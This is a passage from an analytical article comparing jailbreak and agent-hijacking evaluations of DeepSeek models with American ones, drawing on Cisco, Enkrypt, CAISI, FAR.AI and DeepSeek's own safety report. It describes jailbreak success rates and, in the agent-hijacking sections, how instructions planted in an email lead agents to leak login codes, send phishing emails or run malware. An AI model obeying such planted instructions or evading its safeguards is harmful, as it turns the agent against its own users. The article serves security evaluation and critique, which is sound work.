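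Enkrypt's summary compared R1 with Claude 3 Opus on bias, with GPT-4o on toxicity, and with o1 on code and harmful output. Each comparison used the model that gave the largest ratio, excluding Claude on toxicity, where its rate of about zero makes a ratio meaningless. The claim that R1 was three times more biased than Claude left out Enkrypt's finding that both OpenAI models were about as biased as R1.

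Enkrypt claimed that R1 was 3.5 times more likely than o1 to produce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content, but its test covered chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, not radiological or nuclear weapons. The attacks on R1 also failed 87% of the time. To show the danger, Enkrypt published an answer about a chemical agent. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* called the answer a potential biosecurity threat but noted that the science in it had been known for years.

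Enkrypt also asked the models to write malicious software. R1 did so 78% of the time and GPT-4o about 62%. The label "insecure code" for these results is also misleading, because it suggests ordinary programs with accidental security holes.

Enkrypt didn't say how many tests it ran. The smallest number of tests that could produce its toxicity rate of 6.68% is 374, with 25 successes, so that part of the study was probably fairly large. Enkrypt rounded its other rates to whole percentages, and each of those could come from 15 tests or fewer.

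This matters most for the ratios, because a small error in o1's low rate changes them a lot. If Enkrypt ran 100 harmful-content tests on each model and four attacks on o1 succeeded, the 95% interval for o1's rate would be roughly 1% to 10%, and R1's 45% could be anything from 4.5 to 41 times as high. R1 would clearly be worse than o1, but the 11-fold ratio would be very imprecise. The CBRN result would be even less certain. With 100 tests, it would be 13 successes against about four, which is only just significant by Fisher's test (p = 0.04), and with 50 tests it would not be significant.

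Cisco and Enkrypt tested the models separately in the same week. Cisco reported jailbreak success rates of 100% for R1 and 86% for GPT-4o, while Enkrypt reported 45% and about 18%. The firms used different requests and attacks, and they measured success differently. Cisco reported the share of requests for which it found any working jailbreak, and Enkrypt reported the share of its tests in which the jailbreak worked. Both firms still found R1 weakest, GPT-4o next and o1 strongest of the three (Cisco used the preview version of o1), and this shared ranking is more informative than either firm's percentages.

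### Other firms' tests in 2025

Several other companies said in early 2025 that they had jailbroken R1, but most gave examples rather than measurements. Fortune (2025) quoted one of them, the threat intelligence firm Kela, as calling R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT. Kela's analysis, published on the day of the stock market crash, listed kinds of harmful material its researchers had obtained from R1. The list shows that someone could jailbreak R1, but not how often a given attempt would work on R1 or on ChatGPT.

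Cisco's second study, later in 2025, was a better comparison in one respect, because all eight models had open weights. Cisco tested DeepSeek's V3.1 and models from Alibaba, Mistral, Meta, Zhipu AI, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers attacked each model over several messages instead of one, and their success rate ranged from 25.86% against Google's Gemma 3 to 92.78% against Mistral Large 2.

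Cisco singled out three models as especially susceptible this time, according to Computer Weekly, and DeepSeek's was not among them. The three came from Mistral (French), Meta (American) and Alibaba (Chinese). A model from Zhipu AI, which is also Chinese, resisted more than half of the attacks. These results suggest that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks. They don't overturn the January result, because V3.1 is a later model than R1.

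The type of attack can also change how models rank. In Cisco's 2026 study of 15 closed models, the ranking for single-message attacks differed from the ranking for attacks over longer conversations (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 24.7% of the longer ones. Cisco used 2,006 single-message prompts per model in that study, about 40 times as many as it had used on R1.

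### What the firms sell

Each firm's test of R1 also demonstrated something the firm sold. Cisco's test cost under $50, which showed its customers how cheap a check like the one in AI Defense could be. Enkrypt attacked R1 with its own service, Sentry Red Teaming, and ended its report with a description of its platform and its contact details.

The security firms stressed risks to their customers, which reflects their own commercial interest. DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice president, told Wired that jailbreaks become a big deal when companies build models into important systems, because they increase liability and business risk, as Tangermann reported. Filters from Cisco or Enkrypt could help a bank prevent its R1 chatbot from embarrassing it, but they would do nothing about a criminal who downloads R1 and runs it without them.

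In the same week, however, researchers at FAR.AI, a research institute rather than a security vendor, presented DeepSeek's weakness as one that the leading American developers shared. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) called R1's guardrails "illusory and easily removed" and wrote the same of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku.

But a commercial motive doesn't make a measurement wrong. Cisco worked with university researchers, took its requests from a public benchmark and published results that embarrassed Meta, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. A firm that only wanted to frighten people about China could have left those results out. Cisco's advice was also reasonable, because a company running the bare R1 model does need to add its own filters. And CAISI, which has no security product to sell, later found that R1-0528 was much more vulnerable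 to jailbreaks than American models.

The motive is a better reason to doubt what the firms chose to emphasise, such as Cisco's contrast with o1 and Enkrypt's changing comparisons. It may also have affected which results they published. A security firm that found R1 about as safe as competing models would have had little to announce that week and might not have published its results.

Neither firm made it easy for others to repeat its tests, which could have settled such doubts. Cisco's post doesn't list the 50 requests it used or describe the attack in enough detail to copy, and one reader asked for the procedure without getting it. Enkrypt published one sample prompt and answer for most of its categories, but not the full set or the number of tests.

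## What did the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek find?

CAISI reported on 30 September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak than the American models it tested. It also tested agents, AI programs that carry out tasks such as handling someone's email, and found that attackers could turn those built on DeepSeek's models against their users much more often. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described the report as the first comprehensive government comparison of DeepSeek with leading US models.

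The security firms' tests did not show whether R1 was weak because of how DeepSeek trained it or because it had no filters around it. CAISI's results help answer this because one of the American models it tested, gpt-oss, is open-weight like DeepSeek's.

### Which models CAISI compared

CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against four American models: Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, and gpt-oss. OpenAI had released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* pointed out that CAISI's results were already slightly out of date, because DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in the week of the report.

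There were 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Thirteen measured performance, which leaves six for security and political narratives.

NIST's headline findings compare DeepSeek with different sets of American models. The jailbreak finding uses "U.S. reference models", while the hijacking finding uses "U.S. frontier models", which CAISI limited to GPT-5 and Opus 4 in that test. This matters a lot for the claim that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely to obey an attacker, because that comparison excludes gpt-oss.

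### The security scores

In its announcement, NIST gives averages for R1-0528, which it calls DeepSeek's most secure model. Press accounts of the report add scores for particular tests. The table below draws on Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or other private information.

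| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | US models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | Reference models: 8% | NIST |
| Harmful requests answered under public jailbreaks | 95–100% | 5–12% | Ticong |
| Hijacked agents trying to steal two-factor login codes | R1: 37% | 4% | Ticong |
| Hijacked agents producing phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | Leading US model: 0% | Daily Security Review |
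| Misleading CCP narratives, in English | V3.1: 5% | 2–3% | Ticong |
| Misleading CCP narratives, in Chinese | V3.1: 12% | 2–3% | Ticong |

The first two rows differ slightly because R1-0528's 94% falls just outside Ticong's range for DeepSeek. Her figures may come from a different breakdown of the same test. In both rows, DeepSeek's models answered nearly everything, while the American ones answered little.

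R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, even though V3.1 came out three months later. A company that upgraded to V3.1 got a model that was better at programming but easier to attack.

### How to read the 94%

The jailbreak gap is too large to be explained by sampling chance. Suppose CAISI had used only 20 requests per model, fewer than Anthropic's 24, and R1-0528 had answered 19 while an American model answered two. By Fisher's test, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in ten million times.

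Some of Anthropic's 24 requests may have had legitimate uses, but CAISI's were overtly malicious, so there was no good reason for a model to answer any of them.

But the 94% is for jailbroken requests, so it doesn't show how often R1-0528 complies with requests made without a jailbreak. NIST's announcement doesn't give a refusal rate for those, which would be a useful check on Anthropic's finding that the same model refused only 17% of the company's biology questions.

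The American models' 8% shows only that they resist a well-known attack that an amateur could copy from the internet. Developers have had time to train their models against such attacks. A patient attacker who tries one method after another would probably do better. Cisco's search for working jailbreaks had succeeded against GPT-4o 86% of the time, although GPT-5 and Opus 4, which CAISI tested, were newer than anything Cisco tested. DeepSeek also had time to prepare for well-known attacks, but CAISI's attack worked on its most secure model almost every time.

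### Was biology tested?

CAISI tested the models with malicious requests on subjects including biology, hacking and other cybercrime. Under the jailbreak, DeepSeek's models helped with most of the requests, while the American models, including gpt-oss, did not.

This result supports Anthropic's complaint that DeepSeek's models have weak safeguards against biological misuse, and it comes from a tester that doesn't compete with DeepSeek. The support is indirect, because Anthropic didn't say it had used a jailbreak, and the 94% figure covers all the subjects together. R1-0528 could have done somewhat better or worse on biology than on cybercrime.

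Neither the jailbreak test nor the performance benchmarks measured how much an answer would help someone make a weapon. The closest benchmark is GPQA, a set of very hard science questions that includes ordinary biology. CAISI could better judge DeepSeek's hacking ability because it had practical tests for it. In one of these, CVE-Bench, an agent tries to exploit known flaws in websites. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which reprints many of the September scores, lists a success rate of 36.0% for R1-0528 and 66.7% for Opus 4. Anthropic had found the same combination in biology, where DeepSeek's model was more willing to help than Claude but less able to.

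### Agent hijacking

In a hijacking, unlike a jailbreak, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise their inbox when one of the emails contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. A hijacked agent follows that instruction instead of treating it as part of the text to summarise, as a secure agent would.

CAISI tested agent hijacking with AgentDojo, free software from researchers at ETH Zurich. According to an earlier NIST post, AgentDojo simulates four settings (office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging) and gives the agent mock tools. CAISI had already tried the method on an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the simulated DeepSeek tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

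Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than those based on GPT-5 and Opus 4. As with Enkrypt's ratios, this could reflect a large or tiny absolute difference, but the separate results suggest a large one. R1 tried to steal login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. An agent that follows malicious instructions in more than a third of attacks is unfit to handle anyone's email unsupervised. The 37% figure is for R1, however, and R1-0528 was probably somewhat better.

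American agents aren't safe from hijacking either. CAISI later helped analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that they succeeded at least once against every model. NIST warned that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers look for new methods and adapt them to their targets, so a model that does well against known attacks can still fail against a new one.

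The contest also showed that some models fail much more often than others, so the comparison with DeepSeek is still useful. Attacks that worked on the sturdier models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. If DeepSeek's models are among the weaker ones, their users are exposed to many attacks developed against its competitors, as well as those developed against DeepSeek.

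### Bare weights and hosted models

Ticong reported that CAISI ran the models from local weights instead of using the developers' online services. This is plausible for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but it can't be true of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, because their weights aren't public. CAISI must have used a hosted service for those three.

NIST didn't say in its announcement whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters were on during the test. CAISI could have used the same service as any paying customer, or the companies could have given it special access with the filters off. The test would compare the companies' training fairly only if the filters were off.

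Even with the filters on, the test would be useful to, for example, a bank choosing between running its own copy of R1-0528 and subscribing to Claude. The bank would want to know how each performs as it would receive it, filters included. But the test would be a poor guide to whether DeepSeek's own website is less safe than ChatGPT, because DeepSeek may run filters there that CAISI did not test.

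Testing DeepSeek's bare weights can make its models look worse, but it may also make them look less censored than DeepSeek's app. The public chatbot had dodged questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and some of that censorship may come from filters on the service. If so, CAISI's test of political narratives would not have measured it.

### What gpt-oss adds

The gpt-oss results make the uncertainty about filters much less important for jailbreaks. CAISI could run gpt-oss the same way as DeepSeek's models, without any filter from OpenAI, and gpt-oss still declined most of the malicious requests.

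The 8% average also puts an upper limit on gpt-oss's rate. If the average covers all four American models equally, their rates add up to 32%, so gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three answered none. That is about a third of R1-0528's rate. If Ticong's range of 5% to 12% includes gpt-oss, it answered at most 12%. An open-weight model can therefore resist a common jailbreak, and DeepSeek's release of its weights doesn't explain R1-0528's 94% rate.

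For hijacking, however, CAISI found only that gpt-oss equalled or beat every DeepSeek model, a much weaker finding than the one for GPT-5 and Opus 4. If gpt-oss only equalled R1-0528, the 12-fold gap between R1-0528 and the two frontier models would apply to gpt-oss too. The headline hijacking result would then reflect the difference between the most expensive closed models and free ones more than the difference between America and China. If gpt-oss did much better than R1-0528, DeepSeek's training would again be the likelier cause. NIST announced only the frontier comparison, which leaves unclear which of these is true.

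CAISI's results show that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resist a common jailbreak better than DeepSeek trained its models, but one model can't show how American companies generally train their open-weight releases. Cisco had earlier jailbroken Meta's Llama 3.1, another American open-weight model, on 48 of 50 requests.

People who run gpt-oss themselves can also circumvent its safeguards, as NIST noted of open-weight models generally in 2026. The model also scored higher than V3.1 on both hacking benchmarks for which NIST reprinted scores, with 42.2% against 36.7% on CVE-Bench and 49.5% against 40.0% on Cybench. Its refusals would stop a casual user who has found a jailbreak online, but they would do less to stop someone with the skill to retrain the model. DeepSeek's poor safeguards hardly make a difference to that person.

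### How CAISI scored political narratives

CAISI found no standard test of CCP censorship, so it made its own. It asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and in Chinese. For each question, it calculated the percentage of the party's talking points that the model's answer went along with, then averaged these percentages to get the model's score. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models had echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives as the American models had.

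In English, V3.1 repeated 5% of the misleading claims CAISI was looking for, about twice the American models' rate of 2% to 3%. In Chinese, it repeated 12%, four to six times the American rate. Most American users would have encountered the smaller gap.

NIST called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested as of December 2025. It was also DeepSeek's most secure model, so a model can be more resistant to attack without being less censored on Chinese politics.

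The score may miss some censorship. A model that changes the subject when asked about Tiananmen repeats no talking points, so it could presumably score well without answering the question.

CAISI apparently ran the models itself and still found these narratives, so on this point the trust argument against DeepSeek applies to the downloaded weights as well as to the app. The test doesn't show how the narratives got there. DeepSeek could have trained them in deliberately to comply with Chinese law, or the model could have absorbed them from Chinese text. American models also picked up a few, which suggests that this can happen without the developer intending it.

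### Performance and cost

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight performance benchmarks whose scores NIST later reprinted. The gap was small on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, where GPT-5 scored 89.8% and V3.1 89.0%. It was widest in hacking, where GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench and V3.1 40.0%. NIST later found that GPT-5 had looked up solutions online in three Cybench attempts, but this can't explain much of the gap. A score of 73.5% on 40 tasks requires at least five attempts at each, or 200 in all, so three such successes would add at most 1.5 percentage points. V3.1 did better against the other American models, beating Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks and gpt-oss on six. CAISI also found that GPT-5-mini did about as well as V3.1 over the 13 performance benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. Tom's Hardware took this to mean that American models in general were 35% cheaper, but CAISI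 had picked GPT-5-mini because its performance was close to V3.1's, and the result doesn't show how expensive GPT-5 or Opus 4 was. The American cost advantage didn't last, as NIST found in 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks.

### "American vs. adversary AI"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said it showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind" and proved that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". On X, he added that letting "our adversaries" control AI posed serious risks to American security.

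CAISI's own report made more limited claims. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quoted its caveats that CAISI wasn't endorsing any model or calling one superior, and that its methods had known limitations. According to Daily Security Review, the researchers also called their findings preliminary and limited to the subjects they had tested. They noticed that developers tended to report higher scores on a software benchmark than outsiders measured. They attributed this to factors such as the tools an agent has and how much text it may generate, which also affect CAISI's own scores.

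Lutnick's statement that the report is "clear that American AI dominates" is hard to reconcile with these caveats, since the report disclaims any verdict on which model is superior. The scores don't support such a broad claim either, because V3.1 beat gpt-oss on most of the reprinted performance benchmarks. His claim was better supported on security, where the jailbreak gap was very large.

His conclusion about "foreign AI" goes well beyond the tests. CAISI evaluated models from only one foreign company, so its report contains no evidence about French models or even other Chinese ones. The word "adversary" also predates the tests, since CAISI's instructions under the AI Action Plan were to assess "U.S. and adversary AI systems".

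The announcement could also mislead a hurried reader into thinking that DeepSeek's models secretly send passwords to China, which CAISI did not find. It warned that hijacked agents had "exfiltrated user login credentials", meaning that they had sent them to an attacker. In these tests, the attacker was a simulated outsider who had planted instructions in the agent's data.

### Criticism of the report

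The fiercest published attack came from Eric Hartford, who develops open models. His *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford has a stake in the dispute, which he disclosed. He makes "uncensored" models, and so disagrees with CAISI about whether a model should refuse requests at all.

Hartford mainly complained that NIST had blurred the difference in privacy between DeepSeek's app and the downloaded model. Lutnick ignored this difference in his statement. Hartford also stressed, correctly, that the report contained no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors in the weights. But CAISI did not test for backdoors, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that there are none.

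Hartford also went too far when he concluded that a local copy is harmless. He invited readers to run DeepSeek's model on their own computers and watch their network monitors show no traffic. That test would work for a model that only chats. But an agent with access to someone's email needs the network, and an attacker who hijacks it can make it send out the user's passwords, wherever the model is running. Hartford summarized the findings as models responding to prompts "in ways we don't like", which omits hijacking, where someone other than the user writes the malicious prompt.

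Hartford claimed that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models. This overlooks gpt-oss, an open model CAISI tested, which he called "hilariously easy to jailbreak" elsewhere in the essay. CAISI found gpt-oss fairly resistant to the jailbreaking technique it used, but they could both be right if Hartford had a better technique in mind. He reasonably asked why Llama and Mistral were missing. Given Llama's results in Cisco's test, including it might have shown an American model scoring close to DeepSeek, which would have changed readers' impression of how much nationality mattered.

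He also objected to CAISI's private benchmarks, which outsiders can't rerun. Some of the tests were public, including AgentDojo and most of the well-known performance benchmarks. Secrecy is easy to defend for questions about weapons, but harder for 190 questions about Chinese politics, where other researchers might reasonably dispute which narratives CAISI labelled misleading. The best reason for withholding those questions is the one Clark gave for Anthropic's tests, that developers could otherwise game them.

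Hartford accepted the central security finding, that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak than American ones with heavy safety training, and blamed a smaller safety budget. That may well be the cause, but a company that deploys the model gets the same weak safeguards either way. He advised putting a separate filter around any model used in a product, much as Cisco and Enkrypt had recommended. Huawei and Zhejiang University went further and retrained the model itself. Huawei says their version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, blocks nearly all common threats, as Ticong reported.

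NIST doesn't appear to have answered Hartford publicly. It could settle much of the argument by saying whether the American companies' filters were on and by listing gpt-oss's hijacking rate beside the 12-fold figure in its announcement.

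## Did DeepSeek's own tests and later independent ones agree?

DeepSeek's own tests supported its critics' claims about jailbreaks. The company reported in September 2025 that R1, without a filter, gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbroken questions, far more than any of the five other models in the test. It also reported that R1 was about as safe as GPT-4o when nobody tried to trick it, and that a filter made R1 at least as safe as the American models. In 2026, outside testers found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused harmful requests made plainly, but that jailbreaks still nearly always worked.

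### DeepSeek's safety report

The results are in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Nature published it a week after Clark sent his written answers to Congress and 13 days before CAISI's report came out. DeepSeek wrote at least part of the supplement after releasing R1, because it includes scores copied from a website in April 2025 and a comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer than R1. The supplement therefore doesn't show how much safety testing DeepSeek did before the release.

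For the main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 sensitive topics, ranging from terrorism and cybercrime to cheating at school. It then translated them into English, which brought the total to 1,120 questions. GPT-4o sorted the answers into three groups: "unsafe" answers, "safe" ones that dealt with the question and gave suitable warnings, and rejections. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o more than 95% of the time. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreaks picked at random from a collection of 2,232.

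*DeepSeek-R1*, the company's own edition of the paper, gives these results:

| Model | Unsafe, asked directly | Unsafe, jailbroken | Rejected, asked directly | Rejected, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
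| DeepSeek V3, with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |

In the main text of the Nature paper, DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as "moderate" and comparable with GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions, on which the two models' rates of unsafe answers were 25.2% and 22.0%. If they had faced separate sets of 1,120 questions, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The rating isn't fair for jailbroken questions, on which R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. The paper's ethics statement admits that jailbreaks can work on R1, but the 85.9% figure is in the supplement.

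R1 trailed GPT-4o by more than 55 percentage points in DeepSeek's test, compared with 14 in Cisco's. The gap was probably larger in DeepSeek's test because it combined questions with jailbreaks at random, a weaker attack than Cisco's search for a jailbreak that worked on each request. The weaker attack might also have shown a gap between R1 and Llama, but DeepSeek didn't test Llama.

The refusal figures are a reason for caution about tests like Anthropic's. Claude refused fewer of the direct questions than R1 did, 3.6% against 5.6%, but gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers. It apparently answered most questions carefully. A careful answer is clearly better than a refusal when the question is about cheating at school, but there may be no safe way to give a detailed answer to a question about making a weapon.

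The supplement's text also gives a more favourable impression of R1 than its tables do. DeepSeek wrote that R1 does "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions with the filter on, but to 28.9% without it, the highest rate of the six models.

The topics DeepSeek describes testing don't include biological weapons, so its tests didn't address Anthropic's main complaint. DeepSeek also didn't test whether attackers could hijack agents built on R1.

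### What the filter does

DeepSeek's filter first checks the user's question against a list of sensitive words. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3, which checks R1's answer against 11 rules. The system can then withdraw the answer.

On the jailbroken questions, the filter cut R1's rate of unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3%, lower than o1's or Claude's. It did this mostly by blocking, since R1 with the filter rejected 87.3% of the questions. All the questions were about sensitive topics, so the results don't measure how often the filter would block an ordinary user's requests.

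DeepSeek acknowledged that the scores for other companies' models include the effects of whatever filters those companies had running, so the fairest comparison is with R1's filtered score. The unfiltered score matters to anyone who downloads R1.

Like several of its critics, DeepSeek advised developers who build services on R1 to add a filter. It published the instructions it gives V3 so that developers could copy them, and it warned that anyone can retrain a public model in ways that damage its protections.

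One of the 11 rules requires answers to comply with local policies, laws and regulations, and another forbids teaching people to get around network restrictions. In China, rules like these would cover politically censored material as well as crime, which supports the suspicion that the filter causes some of the censorship in DeepSeek's app.

### Did R1's training make it easier to jailbreak?

Cisco had speculated that DeepSeek's training methods compromised R1's safety, but it hadn't tested V3 for comparison. DeepSeek tested both models, and its results support Cisco: without a filter, jailbroken V3 gave unsafe answers 36.4% of the time, compared with 85.9% for R1. Both models were trained from the same base model, so the difference must come from what DeepSeek did afterwards or from R1's habit of reasoning before it answers.

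DeepSeek also said that open models do badly against jailbreaks because people who run them locally have no filter. This can't explain the gap between V3 and R1, since neither had a filter in this comparison.

R1's visible reasoning may be part of the cause. On HarmBench, the set of harmful requests that Cisco also used, DeepSeek scored unfiltered R1 at 35% for safety when it counted the reasoning and 58% when it hid the reasoning. V3 scored 67%, so most of the gap between the two models on that test came from harmful material in R1's reasoning. If the jailbreak test also counted the reasoning, some of the 85.9% may have the same source. The problem is narrower than a general collapse of R1's safety training, but it is still real, because a person looking for dangerous information can read the reasoning as easily as the answer.

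### Stanford's public scores

Independent academics had also compared R1 with American models, and they found little difference. Four of the six public benchmarks in DeepSeek's supplement use scores from HELM, a testing project at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which doesn't sell a competing model. DeepSeek ran the other two benchmarks itself. A higher score means a safer model:

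| Benchmark | Tester | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Safety Tests | HELM | 97.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| BBQ (social bias) | HELM | 96.6 | 95.1 | 97.3 | 92.1 |
| Anthropic Red Team | HELM | 96.2 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 99.7 |
| XSTest | HELM | 95.3 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 96.4 |
| Do-Not-Answer | DeepSeek | 94.8 | 90.6 | 86.2 | 95.9 |
| HarmBench | DeepSeek | 35.0 without filter, 89.3 with | 72.7 | 84.0 | 83.3 |

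R1 came last of these four models on three of the HELM benchmarks, but never by more than 3.5 points. On the bias benchmark it beat both GPT-4o and Claude. Someone who looked only at HELM in April 2025 would have concluded that R1 was about as safe as other models.

These benchmarks are too easy to show much about which models would resist an attacker, since every model scores above 90. XSTest also checks whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, and permissive models do well on that part. The HELM scores are good evidence that R1 refuses some requests, but they do little to rebut Cisco's and CAISI's findings about jailbreaks.

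HarmBench is harder, and unfiltered R1 did very badly on it. DeepSeek blamed questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of a copyrighted song. Those questions may explain some of the failures, but hardly all. R1 lost 65 points, so copyright questions would have to make up nearly two-thirds of the test to explain the whole loss, and copyright is only one of HarmBench's seven categories.

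Other tests gave mixed results on Enkrypt's claim that R1 was three times more biased than Claude. HELM found R1 slightly less biased than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But on DeepSeek's own questions about discrimination, unfiltered R1 gave unsafe answers 19.7% of the time, compared with 8.4% for Claude and 19.1% for GPT-4o. Enkrypt had tested an older Claude model, and "bias" covers many things, so the ratio probably reflects Enkrypt's choice of questions more than R1's behavior.

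To test R1 in more of the languages its users speak, DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages, for a set of 9,330. It gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. Unfiltered R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points and GPT-4o 75.2%. With the filter, R1 earned 85.9%, close to Claude's 88.3%. (The identical 85.9% for jailbreaks is a separate result, on a measure where higher is worse.) GPT-4o scored below 60% in two languages and R1 in none.

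### What DeepSeek discloses

Outsiders can't easily check what DeepSeek taught R1 to avoid. DeepSeek trained a separate model to score R1's answers for safety, using 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. What counted as harmful therefore depended on who wrote the labels and what instructions they followed.

In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* graded what the company had made public. It gave DeepSeek no points on where its human-made training data came from, what instructions the workers received, or how DeepSeek paid and protected them. On the questions about training data, DeepSeek earned 4 of 15 points, for explaining where its machine-generated data came from, what that data was for, and how and why it cleaned its data. The cleaning included automatic removal of hate speech and violent material.

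A low openness score isn't evidence that a model is unsafe. DeepSeek's safety report is also more useful than the score might suggest, because it explains how the company built its tests and includes a result as embarrassing as the 85.9%. Anthropic has published much less about its tests of the same model.

### V4 Pro under attack

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI evaluated it that month. In May, CAISI (2026) published a report that covers capability and cost but no safety tests. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, roughly level with GPT-5. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick ones that made V4 Pro look bad.

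V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher across the seven.

Researchers at FAR.AI, which had called both R1's and GPT-4o's guardrails illusory, provided the missing safety results that month. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported in *Security Stress Test* that V4 Pro refused every harmful request they made directly, but that 98% to 100% of their attacks succeeded in each area they tested.

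The perfect refusal record suggests that DeepSeek's safety training has improved. Anthropic found that R1-0528 refused only 4 of 24 biology questions. V3.2, the model before V4 Pro, refused almost none of the 15 harmful protein-design prompts that Weidener and colleagues gave it. These tests used different questions, so they don't measure the size of the improvement, but the Chinese safety group also reported stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model.

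The results of the attacks are harder to reconcile with DeepSeek's claims for its filter. Struppek and colleagues tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official service for programmers, where one might expect the filter to be running, rather than on a downloaded copy. Yet customers who paid for V4 Pro through that service in May 2026 got far less protection than DeepSeek had reported for filtered R1. Perhaps DeepSeek applies the filter only to its website and app, or had changed it since the R1 tests, or perhaps these attacks were more effective than the ones in its supplement.

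FAR.AI didn't test any American models alongside V4 Pro, so its figures don't show how much further behind DeepSeek was. Given the institute's record with American models, a success rate above zero for GPT-5.5 or Claude wouldn't be surprising.

### CAISI's unadvertised retest

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4's safeguards but put the results in a report on another company's model. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined an open-weight model from the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI. For comparison, CAISI ran the same security and safeguard tests on DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, GPT-5.5, and three versions of Anthropic's Opus.

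GLM-5.2 did well in several of the tests. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on each model, using emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also gave each model 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, with and without jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them in both cases, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably harder to hijack than the other open-weight models, and potentially harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese ones. The comparison included DeepSeek V4.

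These results suggest that DeepSeek's nationality doesn't explain its weakness in 2025, any more than its open weights do.

In biology, however, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions much more often than the American models, and in more detail, whether or not CAISI used a jailbreak. It answered fewer than the other Chinese models did, so DeepSeek V4 must have answered more. This is the closest anyone has come to repeating Anthropic's 2025 result in a test that also included American models. CAISI scored only whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, so a confident wrong answer counted against a model as much as a correct one.

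This seems to contradict FAR.AI's finding that V4 Pro refused every direct request. The results probably differ because the testers asked different kinds of question. FAR.AI's requests were plainly harmful, while CAISI's biology questions were only "sensitive", so some of them, like some of Anthropic's, may have had legitimate uses.

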